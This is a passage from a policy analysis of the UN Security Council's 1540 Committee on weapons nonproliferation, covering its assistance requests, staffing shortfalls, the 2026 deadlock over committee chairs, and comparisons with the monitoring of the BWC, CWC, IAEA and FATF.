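Tajikistan could probably have obtained the detectors without the Committee. The Security Council's counter-terrorism staff had separately recommended strengthening the country's border guards, and the training was also part of a UN project on a treaty against nuclear terrorism that Tajikistan had ratified in 2022. Three staff members of the office that supplied the detectors wrote the account, and they say the guards are now readier to respond. They wrote it within weeks of the delivery, too early to report whether the detectors had found anything or were still working.

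### How many states ask

Few governments ask for assistance through the Committee. Its 2022 review counted 38 requests from 35 states since 2016, roughly six a year from fewer than one in five UN members. Twenty requests were still on its list, though some of these governments may have found help elsewhere without telling the Committee. In 2025 the Committee wrote to 11 states whose requests dated from before 2022, presumably to learn whether they still wanted the help. After more than three years of waiting for an answer, a ministry may no longer employ the official who wrote the request.

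New requests still arrive slowly. The 1540 Committee published one from Madagascar in January 2025 and two more, from Benin and Guatemala, that July. The Gambia submitted one in May 2026.

The low number does not mean that most governments have what they need. According to the Stimson Center, the Committee's experts cannot approach a state unprompted or directly suggest how best to implement the resolution. The Committee also has not developed a systematic way to assess risks. A government therefore has to know what it lacks before it can ask, and the weakest administrations are the least likely to know. In the Stimson Center's view, a country's first priorities depend on what it already cares about and where it can most easily find support. A busy port with poor controls could wait longer for help than a quiet one whose officials write good requests.

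### Visits, plans and contact points

The Committee has three further ways to help governments recognise what they need: country visits, action plans and national points of contact.

The 2022 review counted visits to 16 states, all by invitation. Committee members have sometimes objected to the experts' visits. The 1540 Committee (2013) said the visits were meant to update its information and identify achievements, gaps and needs for assistance. It visited Burkina Faso, Grenada, South Korea and Trinidad and Tobago that year, and Mozambique, Niger and Moldova had also invited it.

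An invitation to the Committee predicts little about what a country will do next, as two of those three countries show. Mozambique sent its first report in 2022, nine years after its invitation. Moldova passed a new law on strategic trade around 2024, with help from American and European advisers. Visits can also serve a narrower purpose. In October 2018, two experts went to Mali to help officials draft a first national report, as the Committee's chair told the UN Security Council in 2019.

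The 2022 review counted 44 action plans from 36 states, up from 31 plans in the spring of 2018. (The Stimson Center gives a figure of 47 states, but it probably counted plans, since several states have submitted more than one.) Nobody compiles figures on how many of the promised steps governments have taken. In 2025 Nigeria held a workshop to approve its plan, Costa Rica held a workshop on its plan, and Kyrgyzstan held a round table on carrying out its plan, eight years after submitting the second version. A plan can remain unfulfilled for years while the government keeps attending meetings about it, as Botswana's missing control list shows.

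Many national contact points appear to work poorly. A survey described by the Stimson Center reached 105 of the 123 states that had named a contact in 2020, and 34 replied. Many of those who replied had difficulty with reporting and were unsure of their role. They are probably more engaged than those who did not reply, so these problems may be more common among the rest.

Turnover adds to the problem, as Hamilton observed. During 2025 the Committee logged updated contact details for 18 states, twice for Singapore and Qatar, and a first contact for Bhutan. Some of these updates may only be new telephone numbers. UNODA offers online courses, and in December 2025 the Committee's chair opened a training course for contacts in Latin America and the Caribbean.

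### Laws, equipment and workshops

Reports on assistance tend to count activities, so a seminar counts as much as a new law. A more useful measure is what each country had in place when the assistance ended.

| Country | Help | Latest result on record |
|---|---|---|
| Moldova | American and European legal advice | Strategic trade control law, by late 2024 |
| Tajikistan | UN equipment and training | 30 detectors and 28 trained guards, October 2024 |
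| Vietnam | Seven drafting workshops | Law still in draft, late 2024 |
| Botswana | Workshops and the Pretoria exchange | No control list or export regulations, November 2025 |
| Guatemala | Round table on an action plan, 2017 | New request for assistance, 2025 |
| The Gambia | Two-day workshop, July 2026 | Discussion of gaps and needs |

Moldova is the clearest case of assistance that ended in a law. The two programmes that advised it report that the law meets both Resolution 1540 and EU requirements. The EU requirements may have mattered more, because Moldova has been a candidate for EU membership since 2022 and must adopt EU rules to join. The advisers very likely improved the text and sped up the work, but they did not have to persuade the government that it needed a law.

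Tajikistan obtained a control that worked, at least when it was delivered. The Caribbean programme that Hamilton ran went further than a workshop by producing a model law, but each parliament still had to adopt it.

Workshops can be a necessary, if slow, stage of legislative work. Each of Vietnam's seven workshops dealt with drafting, and the latest introduced chapters on trade controls and proliferation financing. The two-day meeting in The Gambia, covered in The Point's *Gambia strengthens national security framework through UN Resolution 1540 implementations* (2026), was instead a general workshop to raise awareness, where officials, academics and civil society groups examined existing laws and looked for gaps. It took place only two months after the government's request, much faster than anything Tajikistan received, but it is easier to respond quickly with a meeting than with other kinds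 of help.

The same risk applies to regional events. In December 2025, UNODA, South Africa, the EU and Germany's export control office held a three-day workshop in Pretoria on managing trade in dual-use goods. UNODA's *African States Explore Incentives, Challenges and Solutions* calls it a significant step towards stronger regional capacities. Whether that proves true will depend on what the participants' governments do afterwards, which UNODA could check with little effort by asking them a year later which regulations they had issued.

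### The providers' reply

People who run assistance programmes can reasonably reply to the poor matchmaking figures that most aid never goes through the Committee, because governments deal directly with donors instead. Buis and Martínez attribute this view to several observers, who think the mechanism has not been particularly successful at matching requests with providers.

The two largest providers of help with export controls, the US State Department's Export Control and Related Border Security programme and the EU's Partner-to-Partner programme, describe their work in the same issue of UNICRI's journal. Together they advise on laws and control lists and train customs officers, prosecutors and companies. The EU programme has offered help to 53 countries, while 35 countries asked the Committee for help of any kind between 2016 and 2022. Besides Moldova, their accounts mention Qatar, which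 passed a strategic trade law in 2024, and list Kenya, Vietnam, the Maldives, Tunisia and Chile as making important progress.

Smaller organisations also work outside the matchmaking system. VERTIC, a London-based research group, has written toolkits to help governments draft laws on these weapons, and the Stimson Center recruited lawyers and students to prepare model legislation for Caribbean states free of charge.

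This reply largely answers the charge that assistance achieves nothing, but it is a weaker defence of the Committee. If Moldova's law came from advisers in Washington and Brussels, the Committee's request system had little to do with it. The resolution itself may still have helped by giving donors a common standard and recipients a respectable reason to accept help. The American and European officials cite it throughout their account, but the United States had already been pressing countries such as Malaysia to tighten their export controls before the Council adopted it.

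The assistance providers also reported their own results. They name laws that passed and countries close to passing them, but mention no project that failed or lapsed. Their list is hard to verify. It places Kenya among the countries still working towards a legal framework, although the Peddling Peril Index had rated Kenya's law as comprehensive about a year earlier. Both descriptions could be accurate if officials could not yet apply the law because Kenya had no licensing process. In that case, the index would reflect the law's passage, while the providers would know from dealing with the officials how much work remained.

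Another drawback of aid that bypasses the Committee, according to Buis and Martínez, is that it tends to follow donors' priorities rather than the needs governments described in their requests. The European Union's ambassador to The Gambia said in July 2026 that the EU had given more than €6 million since 2006 for disarmament and non-proliferation activities, including legal reform and border management. That comes to about €300,000 a year and probably covers only the money the EU sends through the UN, since its own export control programme works in dozens of countries. A donor that controls the larger budget will naturally spend it on the ports and laboratories that worry it most. That may be the better use of the money, because the Committee has no way of ranking risks. But a small government whose needs interest no donor has only the Committee's list of requests, where some have stayed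 for years.

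## How politics and resources limited the Committee

Requests for help can wait for years, partly because few people handle them and partly because those people need the consent of fifteen governments for much of what they do. Budget and staffing figures show the shortage of people. The best public evidence of the politics comes from Security Council meetings, where members discuss the Committee's work every year. These meetings make each government's position fairly clear, but they are less useful for establishing who blocked a particular decision, because members raise their objections inside the Committee and do not always name the objector in public.

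### Money and experts

The Committee's direct budget grew from about $2.1 million in 2006, its first full year with experts on the staff, to $3.1 million in 2011, according to Cupitt's article for the Arms Control Association. These figures cover UN Secretariat staff, experts' fees, official travel and running costs. Little of the increase paid for more expertise. Cupitt attributes most of it to one senior Secretariat post, larger travel budgets, and the cost of moving the experts' offices while the UN renovated its headquarters.

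He estimates that a sound assessment of one country's export controls, including fieldwork, can cost more than $100,000. At that price, assessing all 192 states in the 2011 report would have cost about $19 million, or roughly six times that year's budget. Export controls are also only one of the duties in the resolution. Reading laws in New York is far cheaper, so the Committee would probably have relied on documents even if its mandate had allowed it to judge enforcement.

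The number of experts has not kept up with the number of states they follow.

| Date | Experts in post | States covered | States per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2006 | 8 | 129 | 16 |
| April 2011 | 8 | 192 | 24 |
| Mid-2012 | 2 | 193 | 97 |
| March 2026 | 6 | 193 | 32 |

The number of experts fell to two just after the Council had given the Committee a ten-year mandate and a longer list of tasks. The Council had also asked the Committee to advise it by 31 August 2011 on how to reorganise the experts, but the Committee delivered its advice on 30 December. A further report, on support from the Secretariat, was due in January 2012 and was still unfinished in mid-2012. Two experts were doing the work when the Council raised the number of posts from eight to nine on 29 June 2012.

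Meanwhile, demand for the experts' time had grown. Committee members and experts took part in 17 outreach events in 2005 and 54 in 2011. Governments and international organisations each wanted the Committee's advice before acting, and Cupitt calls it perverse that the Committee fell further behind as their interest in the resolution grew.

The recent figures are harder to interpret. What's In Blue gives 26 outreach events for 2025, about half the number for 2011. But UNODA gives the same figure for the months from August 2025 to the Council's briefing in March 2026, a rate of about forty a year. *Strengthening UNSCR 1540* (Kazmi 2025) reports 33 requests for assistance from 24 states in 2024 and 2025, compared with 38 requests in the whole period covered by the 2022 review. Either governments are asking for help much more often, or the new figure includes old requests that are still open.

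Outside money is also tight. In March 2026 UNODA brought UN bodies and regional coordinators together to discuss sharing the costs of their work on the resolution, in what it called an "increasingly constrained and competitive funding environment". Many of the workshops depend on donors such as Germany, which paid for the April 2026 workshop on Costa Rica's action plan.

A small staff matters less if it concentrates on the greatest dangers, but the Committee's members have never agreed on which obligations to put first. Cupitt describes meetings where delegates spent an inordinate amount of time editing texts and deciding whom to add to e-mail lists for material already on the Committee's website. The delegates, mostly generalists in security policy, could do little strategic planning without guidance from their capitals. Russia suggested in 2009 that specialists from the capitals join the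 meetings, and the Council took up the idea in 2011.

### The briefing of 16 March 2026

Three of the Committee's nine expert posts were empty in March 2026. Money does not explain the vacancies, because the Council had authorised all nine posts and the Committee was still considering how to fill the empty ones. The Committee also had no chair when the Council held its annual briefing on the Committee on 16 March, so the United States gave the briefing as Council president for the month.

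According to UNODA, all fifteen members affirmed the resolution's value, and many called for full staffing and the prompt appointment of chairs. Both steps depended on agreement among those members.

The Council's ten elected members usually chair its committees and working groups. They agree on a list of chairs among themselves and send it to the five permanent members for approval. Members treat the list as a package, so a dispute over one committee leaves every committee without a chair. They are supposed to agree provisionally on the following year's chairs by 1 October, but they have never met that deadline, according to Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026).

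In 2025 the delay in naming chairs lasted five months. The Procedure of the UN Security Council's *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* attributes part of the delay to several of the five new members wanting to chair the same bodies. The UN Security Council's *Note by the President of the Security Council* (2025) named the chairs on 29 May, which left Panama's ambassador seven months to lead the 1540 Committee.

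The first dispute over the list for 2026 was about who would chair the Haiti sanctions committee. The United States opposed Colombia's bid, apparently because of tensions between President Trump and Colombia's president, Gustavo Petro. Colombia gave up the bid in December 2025, and some members expected a quick agreement.

A dispute over Iran then prevented the appointment of a chair. The 2015 nuclear deal had suspended UN sanctions on Iran but included a "snapback" mechanism for restoring them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China consider the move invalid and do not recognise the committee that oversees those sanctions, so they refused a list of committee chairs that included one for that body. France, the United Kingdom and the United States refused to leave it out.

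In the spring, Colombia proposed a compromise in which the Iran committee would appoint its own chair at a meeting, and the Council would then publish the names of the other committees' chairs. The three western powers accepted, although they had strongly opposed treating the Iran committee separately. China and Russia apparently did not accept, because the plan still required the Iran committee to meet.

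On 19 August the elected members and the five countries due to join the Council in 2027 publicly called the delay the longest in the Council's history (Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Joint press stakeout on subsidiary bodies*). In *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* (Massoud, 2026), Daniel Forti of the International Crisis Group said that Russia, with China's implicit support, was retaliating for the return of the Iran sanctions. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, accused western members of refusing to reconsider sanctions that no longer fitted the circumstances.

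The dispute over the Iran sanctions left the 1540 Committee without a chair, although the Committee has no role in those sanctions. The immediate damage was modest. The United Kingdom, which usually serves as vice-chair and held the Council presidency in February, proposed the Committee's programme for the year, and the members did not block it. In April, Bahrain's ambassador, as Council president that month, had an expert read out closing remarks at the Costa Rican workshop.

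But a president who serves for one month has little time to learn the subject while also running the rest of the Council's business. These caretakers have carried out only urgent tasks. Some members apparently prefer this, because there would be less pressure to agree on chairs if the committees worked normally. Bodies with more to negotiate have suffered more than the 1540 Committee. The working group on children and armed conflict had only half of 2025 to work in. It adopted conclusions on one country report and built up a backlog of seven.

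Security Council Report lists several remedies. Members that stay on the Council could keep their chairs from year to year, a vice-chair could take over when members cannot agree on a chair, or the Council could assign the posts by alphabetical order or by lot. Under a vice-chair rule, the United Kingdom would probably have run the 1540 Committee throughout 2026, and Russia might not have accepted that for so long.

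### How one objection holds up the work

The Committee's consensus rule gives every member a similar hold over its daily business.

| Decision | What a single member can do | Recent outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Filling expert posts | Withhold approval of a candidate | Three of nine posts vacant in March 2026 |
| Sending experts to an event | Object before the deadline | Experts missed regional meetings in 2025 |
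| Annual programme of work | Refuse the text | No agreed programme for 2025, according to Kazmi that December |
| Technical guides | Resist a draft | First guide about three years after the Council's 2022 mandate |

The clearest evidence of an objection concerns travel. At a Council briefing in November 2025, the United States expressed disappointment that the experts could not attend regional and subregional meetings because one member opposed it, and said such restrictions undermine non-proliferation efforts worldwide. What's In Blue does not name the member, though Russia opposed what it saw as attempts to expand the experts' activities beyond their mandate at the same briefing. The reasons for the three vacancies are less certain. UN recruitment can be slow for ordinary reasons, so the vacancies do not prove that anyone rejected a candidate.

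Events in 2025 and 2026 suggest that the Committee's routine work can continue despite considerable obstruction. In 2025 it had a chair for seven months but, according to Kazmi, no agreed programme. It still held an open briefing at which 42 states spoke. In 2026 it had a programme by March but no chair. Obstruction does the most harm to work that needs fresh agreement, such as new guidance, a new kind of visit or a decision about priorities.

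The United States wants the Committee to supervise the experts less closely, while Russia wants the Committee to direct them strictly. Russia's position has some merit. Experts who could travel and advise without approval might promote standards that the Council's members had never agreed to, and governments that feared such interference in 2004 might become wary again. Consensus also makes it difficult for a state to dismiss a matrix as the opinion of one bloc. But the experts generally travel to events that a government or regional organisation has arranged, so one member's objection deprives the hosts of help they wanted.

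Any of the Committee's fifteen members can raise this kind of objection, and the public may never learn which of them did. In the Council, only the five permanent members have a veto. They cast it in a public vote, and since 2022 a veto has also triggered a debate in the General Assembly. An objection in the Committee therefore carries much less political risk for a government than a veto, and a government can object over matters as small as a single trip.

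### Disputes over the Committee's scope

Russia and China have long argued that each state is responsible for its own implementation, and that the Committee should not create an expectation that states will adopt its preferred practices. Wuchte reported in 2024 that Russia was resisting any implementation guide drafted by the UN, which disappointed those who carry out the resolution. Russia takes a similarly narrow view of new technologies and of anything that resembles oversight of governments.

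The Council weakened the case against guides in 2022, when all its members, including Russia, voted for the resolution renewing the Committee's mandate. The Committee developed its guide on export controls under that resolution. The guide had to be voluntary, and members took about three years to agree on it.

The resolution relies on international and national lists, and the Committee cannot add new technologies such as gene synthesisers or AI chips to them. Russia therefore has a reasonable textual argument that deciding which technologies to control is not the Committee's job. But states must outlaw weapons in private hands however the weapons are made. The prohibitions would cover a person who used an AI model to help design a pathogen as a weapon, and the reliance on lists does not stop the Committee from asking governments how they are preparing for such a case. Wuchte would like the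 Committee to consider extending trade controls to AI and advances in biology, but found it reluctant even to discuss the subject.

Pakistan and China also worry that controls on technology will keep developing countries from using it peacefully, and China sponsored a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2021. Kazmi, an adviser in the Pakistani body that oversees the country's nuclear forces, argues in a personal capacity that Resolution 1540 has kept its legitimacy because it applies to every state without singling any out. He thinks it will lose that legitimacy if states come to see it as a barrier to nuclear energy or biotechnology. He also wants the groups of exporting states that write the main control lists to work more closely with capable non-members, which would benefit Pakistan as one of them.

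The United States replies, as in the argument over travel, that restricting the experts weakens everyone's defences against proliferation. Western governments can also point out that controls need not conflict with access. Wuchte argues that firms prefer to trade with countries with strong controls, since a supplier that unwittingly helps a smuggler can lose its investors' confidence. His argument is more persuasive for a port that handles foreign goods than for a country that the exporting groups exclude for political reasons.

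As a compromise, Kazmi proposes adding a voluntary annex on emerging technologies to the matrix. It could contain a shared glossary, sample compliance checklists for companies in AI, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing, and an optional statement that firms could file with their own government to confirm their safeguards. The annex would be easier to adopt because it would create no new reporting or verification duties, but governments would learn only what firms chose to declare, and nobody would check it.

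For now, most of this discussion takes place outside the Committee. UNODA runs an initiative called 1540 TechHorizon, and semiconductors, AI and biotechnology were a central theme of a Japanese and Philippine forum on export controls, held for officials and companies in Manila in March 2026. Participants in such forums can share ideas without the agreement of fifteen governments, but they cannot change the matrix, which the Committee last revised in 2017.

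### The end of two expert panels

Wuchte warned in 2024 that the 1540 Committee could suffer the same fate as the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea. A panel of experts had investigated breaches of those sanctions and reported them to the Council, which renewed the panel's mandate a year at a time. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal, China abstained, and the panel closed.

Russia had a motive to end the panel's investigations because it was a subject of them. In *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, a sharply critical commentary, Kenyon (2026) writes that the panel's last report confirmed several violations Russia had committed in cooperation with North Korea. As a permanent member of the Security Council, Russia also had the power to end the investigations.

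The UN sanctions on Iran restored in September 2025 came with a similar panel. Secretary-General António Guterres proposed members for it, but *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council never appointed any, because appointments require consensus. On 17 September 2026, nine days before the panel's mandate expired, Russia and China vetoed an American draft resolution to extend it for a year. Eleven members voted in favour, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

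The American representative, Jennifer Locetta, told the Council that the experts would have exposed Iran's illicit dealings with partner countries. She called the vetoes part of a wider effort to stifle reporting and said members had also delayed or refused expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

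Russia objected on legal grounds, arguing that the 2015 resolution behind the nuclear deal had expired on 18 October 2025 and that there was no basis even for holding the meeting, as Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026) reports. The British had answered this argument at another meeting on the Iran committee, summarised in UN Press' *10168th Meeting (PM)*. According to the United Nations transcript, they said that the three European governments had followed the agreed procedure and completed it before the expiry date. Russia's legal objection may be sincere, but it cannot explain the North Korean case, where nobody disputed that the sanctions were in force.

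The 1540 Committee is better protected against a veto. Its mandate runs until 30 November 2032, so no member gets a yearly chance to end it. Closing it sooner would take a new resolution, which the United States, France or the United Kingdom could veto. Governments also have less reason to attack the Committee because it does not investigate violations or accuse anyone, although this restraint limits its effect on enforcement.

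The Committee is more likely to be left without experts, as the Iran panel was, than to be ended by a veto. A long mandate guarantees that the expert posts exist, but not that anyone fills them. In mid-2012 the Committee had two experts and came close to existing only on paper, without any member having to vote against it.

Kazmi sees the failure of sanctions monitoring as a reason to value Resolution 1540, whose obligations bind every state even when the Council is divided. Those obligations would still apply without the Committee, but tracking how states carry them out depends on it.

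Governments can also move monitoring out of the Council. After the North Korea panel closed, states including France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States set up their own monitoring team, and the Associated Press reports that they could do the same for Iran. Russia and China have no say over such a team's staff or reports. But the team has no UN mandate, and countries that distrust its founders can more easily dismiss its findings.

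### Preparations for the 2027 review

The 1540 Committee published a multi-year outreach programme on 17 December 2025, two days after posting its working method for the 2027 review. The experts have since begun updating the matrices, and the Committee invited governments to send new information by the end of May 2026.

With six experts, each would have to update about 32 files, 50% more than if all nine posts were filled. Every draft matrix must also go through the Committee's working group and back to the government concerned, so a surge of drafts in 2027 could cause delays even if the experts finish on time.

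The Committee seems likely to keep the 2017 form of the matrix, given the disagreements over new technologies. If it does, the totals for 2022 and 2027 will be easier to compare than those for 2016 and 2022.

The Committee's leadership is less certain. Security Council Report warned in July that the dispute over the 2026 chairs could also delay negotiations for 2027, because incoming members did not know which positions would be open. The Council also had yet to choose a successor to Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December 2026. On 5 December, Guterres described the Council as "paralysed" by divisions among the great powers, according to Global Issues' *‘Paralysed’ Security Council stalls UN chief election* (2026). The next Secretary-General will appoint experts with the Committee's approval. If the Council again needs until late May to agree on chairs, the new head of the 1540 Committee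 will have about seven months to get fifteen governments to agree to the review's conclusions.

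## How other international monitoring arrangements compare

The 1540 Committee's small staff and consensus rule explain part of its record, but the Security Council also gave it weak tools from the start. Five other international arrangements, several of which serve as models in proposals for AI oversight, use different tools. Each differs from the Committee in more than one way, and each adds or lacks something important.

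| Arrangement | Who supplies the information | Who checks it | Does anyone name states publicly? | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1540 Committee | Governments; experts add official documents | Nobody, beyond reading the documents | No ranking; matrices are public if the state agrees | Nothing automatic |
| Biological Weapons Convention reports | Governments, once a year | Nobody | Only as having reported or not | Nothing automatic; a member may complain to the Security Council |
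| Chemical Weapons Convention | Governments, in declarations | International inspectors | Sometimes, in serious cases | Members may suspend a state's rights or go to the UN |
| IAEA safeguards | Governments, in accounts of nuclear material | International inspectors | Yes, when the board finds non-compliance | Report to the Security Council |
| Financial Action Task Force | Governments and visiting assessors | Assessors from other governments and organisations | Yes, through ratings and lists | Closer monitoring, listing and, rarely, financial countermeasures |
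| Counter-Terrorism Committee | Governments and visiting experts | The Committee's experts, if the host agrees | Rarely, because most reports stay confidential | Recommendations |

### Biological weapons: reports that nobody checks

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned biological weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange annual reports, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about their biological work. The reports are due every 15 April and use six standard forms, which cover subjects such as laboratories, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine plants.

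CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a bulletin on Biological Weapons Convention meetings, counted 106 reports from members in 2023 and a record 113 in 2024. The convention had 190 members by the end of 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*, so about 60 per cent reported in 2024. At a Geneva meeting in August 2025, the head of the convention's support unit said that members had already sent 102 reports that year, 14 more than by the same point in 2024, according to the transcript in the UN's *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025). Sixty-three members had reported in each of the previous six years, and 35 had never reported, down from 62 in 2020.

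This is a better reporting record than that of the 1540 Committee, which received reports from only 75 states in the six years before its 2022 review. Neither body can penalise states for not reporting. The annual deadline and standard forms, which the 1540 reports lack, probably explain part of the difference. Training may also have helped, as the support unit has run 55 training events since 2022. Filling in the forms, like preparing the 1540 reports, brings together ministries that rarely talk to each other, as CBW Events notes.

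Few governments read each other's reports. The support unit polled about 60 national officials at a workshop in late 2024, and 59 per cent said they never or hardly ever looked at other countries' reports, while only 7 per cent did so regularly. Outside researchers could not read 65 per cent of the 2025 reports because members had restricted them to other governments. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, also questions whether the reports are complete and accurate. The head of the support unit said that members had not designed the reports for judging compliance and that they were no substitute for verification.

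The Soviet Union showed how little self-reporting under the Biological Weapons Convention can reveal. It was one of the convention's three official keepers, yet it ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. From 1987 the Soviet Union submitted annual reports that left out the programme. Western governments learned its scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

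Members of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tried to add inspections in the 1990s, but the negotiations collapsed in 2001. They are now trying to agree on a more modest reform by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that members had formally agreed about nine-tenths of a draft text by August. It also reports that Iran and Russia had raised objections at recent sessions and that the United States had questions about the words "legally binding". The next session opens on 7 December 2026. CBW Events credits the convention with playing a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people feared. That may be right, but the limited spread is weak evidence that the convention worked, just as the absence of terrorist weapons after 2004 is weak evidence that Resolution 1540 did.

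### Chemical weapons: declarations and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, relies on inspections as well as reports from its members. Members must declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and many commercial chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) then count the munitions, watch governments destroy them, and visit industrial plants to check the declarations. By July 2023 members had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

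That figure measures change at the last of the four levels, actual access to the dangerous item, and the 1540 Committee has no comparable figure. Destroying nerve agent does more to keep it from thieves than a law against stealing it.

Chemical weapons inspectors are much better at checking what a government declares than at finding what it does not. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile of about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed by Soviet chemists. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility. Russia had never declared a Novichok programme.

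The convention lets any member with such suspicions demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, and the OPCW's executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters majority. In almost thirty years no member has ever demanded one. Governments may fear that inspectors would arrive too late to find evidence and so appear to clear the suspect, or that the accused would demand an inspection in return. Members of a monitoring body may therefore not use a strong power even if they have it, and the 1540 Committee's members have been reluctant to use even mild ones.

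### Iraq and the rewriting of nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also had trouble with undeclared activity, and its members changed the rules in response. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, on all their nuclear material. The standard agreement, dating from 1972, requires governments to report their stocks and lets inspectors verify the amounts.

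Iraq had such an agreement and received inspectors regularly, but it pursued a secret weapons programme, partly in buildings next to the ones they visited. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning et al., 2010), a history written for the US Department of Energy, attributes the inspectors' failure to detect the programme mainly to the agreement. It essentially limited them to particular points in declared facilities and gave them little information about nuclear work elsewhere in the country. They discovered the programme in 1991, after Iraq lost the Gulf War and had to admit inspectors with far wider rights.

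The IAEA first did what it could under its existing powers. In 1992 its board changed when governments must hand over designs of new nuclear plants, so that inspectors would know of a plant when the government decided to build it. Other changes needed new legal authority. The IAEA drafted a text in 1996, a committee of member states revised it between July 1996 and April 1997, and the board approved it that May. The result, the Model Additional Protocol, gives inspectors several further rights in states that accept it:

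- Governments must report on a much wider range of nuclear work, including research, plans and exports of specialised equipment.
- Inspectors can enter every building on a nuclear site.
- They can ask to visit other places when a government's information is inconsistent or raises a question.
- They can take environmental samples, such as dust from surfaces, outside known facilities and test them for traces of nuclear material.

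Rosenthal and colleagues attribute the agreement to American leadership, steady support from the IAEA's staff, and the nuclear powers' willingness to accept at least some of the measures themselves. Alarm over Iraq and North Korea also helped, and Iraq, having been defeated, had little power to object. But members weakened the text during negotiations. The IAEA had proposed that governments report both imports and exports of nuclear equipment and that inspectors verify the reports. The final version requires governments to report only exports and does not provide for systematic verification.

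Each state also decides whether to accept the Protocol. By March 2009, 85 states without nuclear weapons had done so, but Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, all with more than one nuclear facility, had not. As of June 2025, 138 states had both a comprehensive agreement and the Protocol in force (IAEA, 2025).

The IAEA is open about the limits of its assurances. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 states, having found no sign of undeclared activity there. For 61 other states with the Additional Protocol, it could conclude only that the material they had declared remained in peaceful use. The first group still had 75 states in 2026, according to the EU (2026).

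### Iran in 2026

Inspectors still need the host government to let them in. On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a new uranium enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that morning, and the United States later joined in. Iran has not let inspectors into any of the bombed sites since. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the agency does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

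The IAEA reported that Iran had built up more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. Nobody outside Iran has publicly accounted for it since the strikes. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, writes that the only inspections in the quarter before the board's November meeting were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

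The IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026. On 9 September it voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against, which makes Council action unlikely according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). After a similar report in 2006, the Council demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear work and later imposed several rounds of sanctions. The inspectors' findings were clear both times, but in 2026 Russia and China, both permanent members, no longer wanted to act on them.

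Iran argues that the strikes have made safe access to the bombed sites "materially impossible" and that inspections must be part of a wider diplomatic settlement. The head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, sees no technical obstacle. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that he repeated his request for access at a Security Council meeting in October, after a second war, which began on 28 February, had damaged more nuclear sites. Iran's technical argument looks weak, but its political one is harder to dismiss because the United States bombed the sites it now wants inspectors to visit. Other governments may conclude that declaring a nuclear plant reveals its location to their enemies.

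In 1992, samples taken by the International Atomic Energy Agency did not match North Korea's account of its plutonium. North Korea refused the special inspection that the agency requested, eventually left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

The IAEA could not stop either country, but other governments know which material in Iran is unaccounted for and since when, which gives them a basis for negotiating or acting. If a government stopped cooperating with the 1540 Committee, the only sign would be a matrix that gradually went out of date.

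### Money laundering: ratings and public lists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), founded in 1989 by a group of mostly rich countries, writes the international rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. It began much like the 1540 Committee. Its members relied on reviewing one another and explicitly rejected blacklists. They reversed that position in 2000, and since 2010 they have used a more formal system of public lists.

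About once a decade, a team of experts from other governments and international organisations examines a country's laws and then visits to see how they work. The FATF or one of its regional partners publishes the team's report, which rates the country on each standard. Since 2013 the assessors have also rated effectiveness, such as whether the authorities investigate cases and confiscate money. A country with serious weaknesses can be placed on the "grey list", where it must promise reforms and accept frequent follow-up, or on the "blacklist". The FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

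*Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) studied whether the Financial Action Task Force's (FATF) lists lead states to change their laws. The FATF lists countries at different times and leaves most of them off, so Morse had a comparison group, which researchers lack for Resolution 1540. She used a duration model to estimate how much more likely a country was to pass a law in a given period once it was listed. She found that listing significantly increased the number of states that made terrorist financing a crime.

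She explains this by arguing that banks move money away from listed countries. According to UCLA's summary of her later book, domestic banks that lose foreign business then press their government for new laws. To test the first step, she used quarterly figures from 2010 to 2015 on cross-border bank liabilities, which are roughly what a country's banks owe abroad. Listing was associated with a fall of about 14 per cent in these liabilities.

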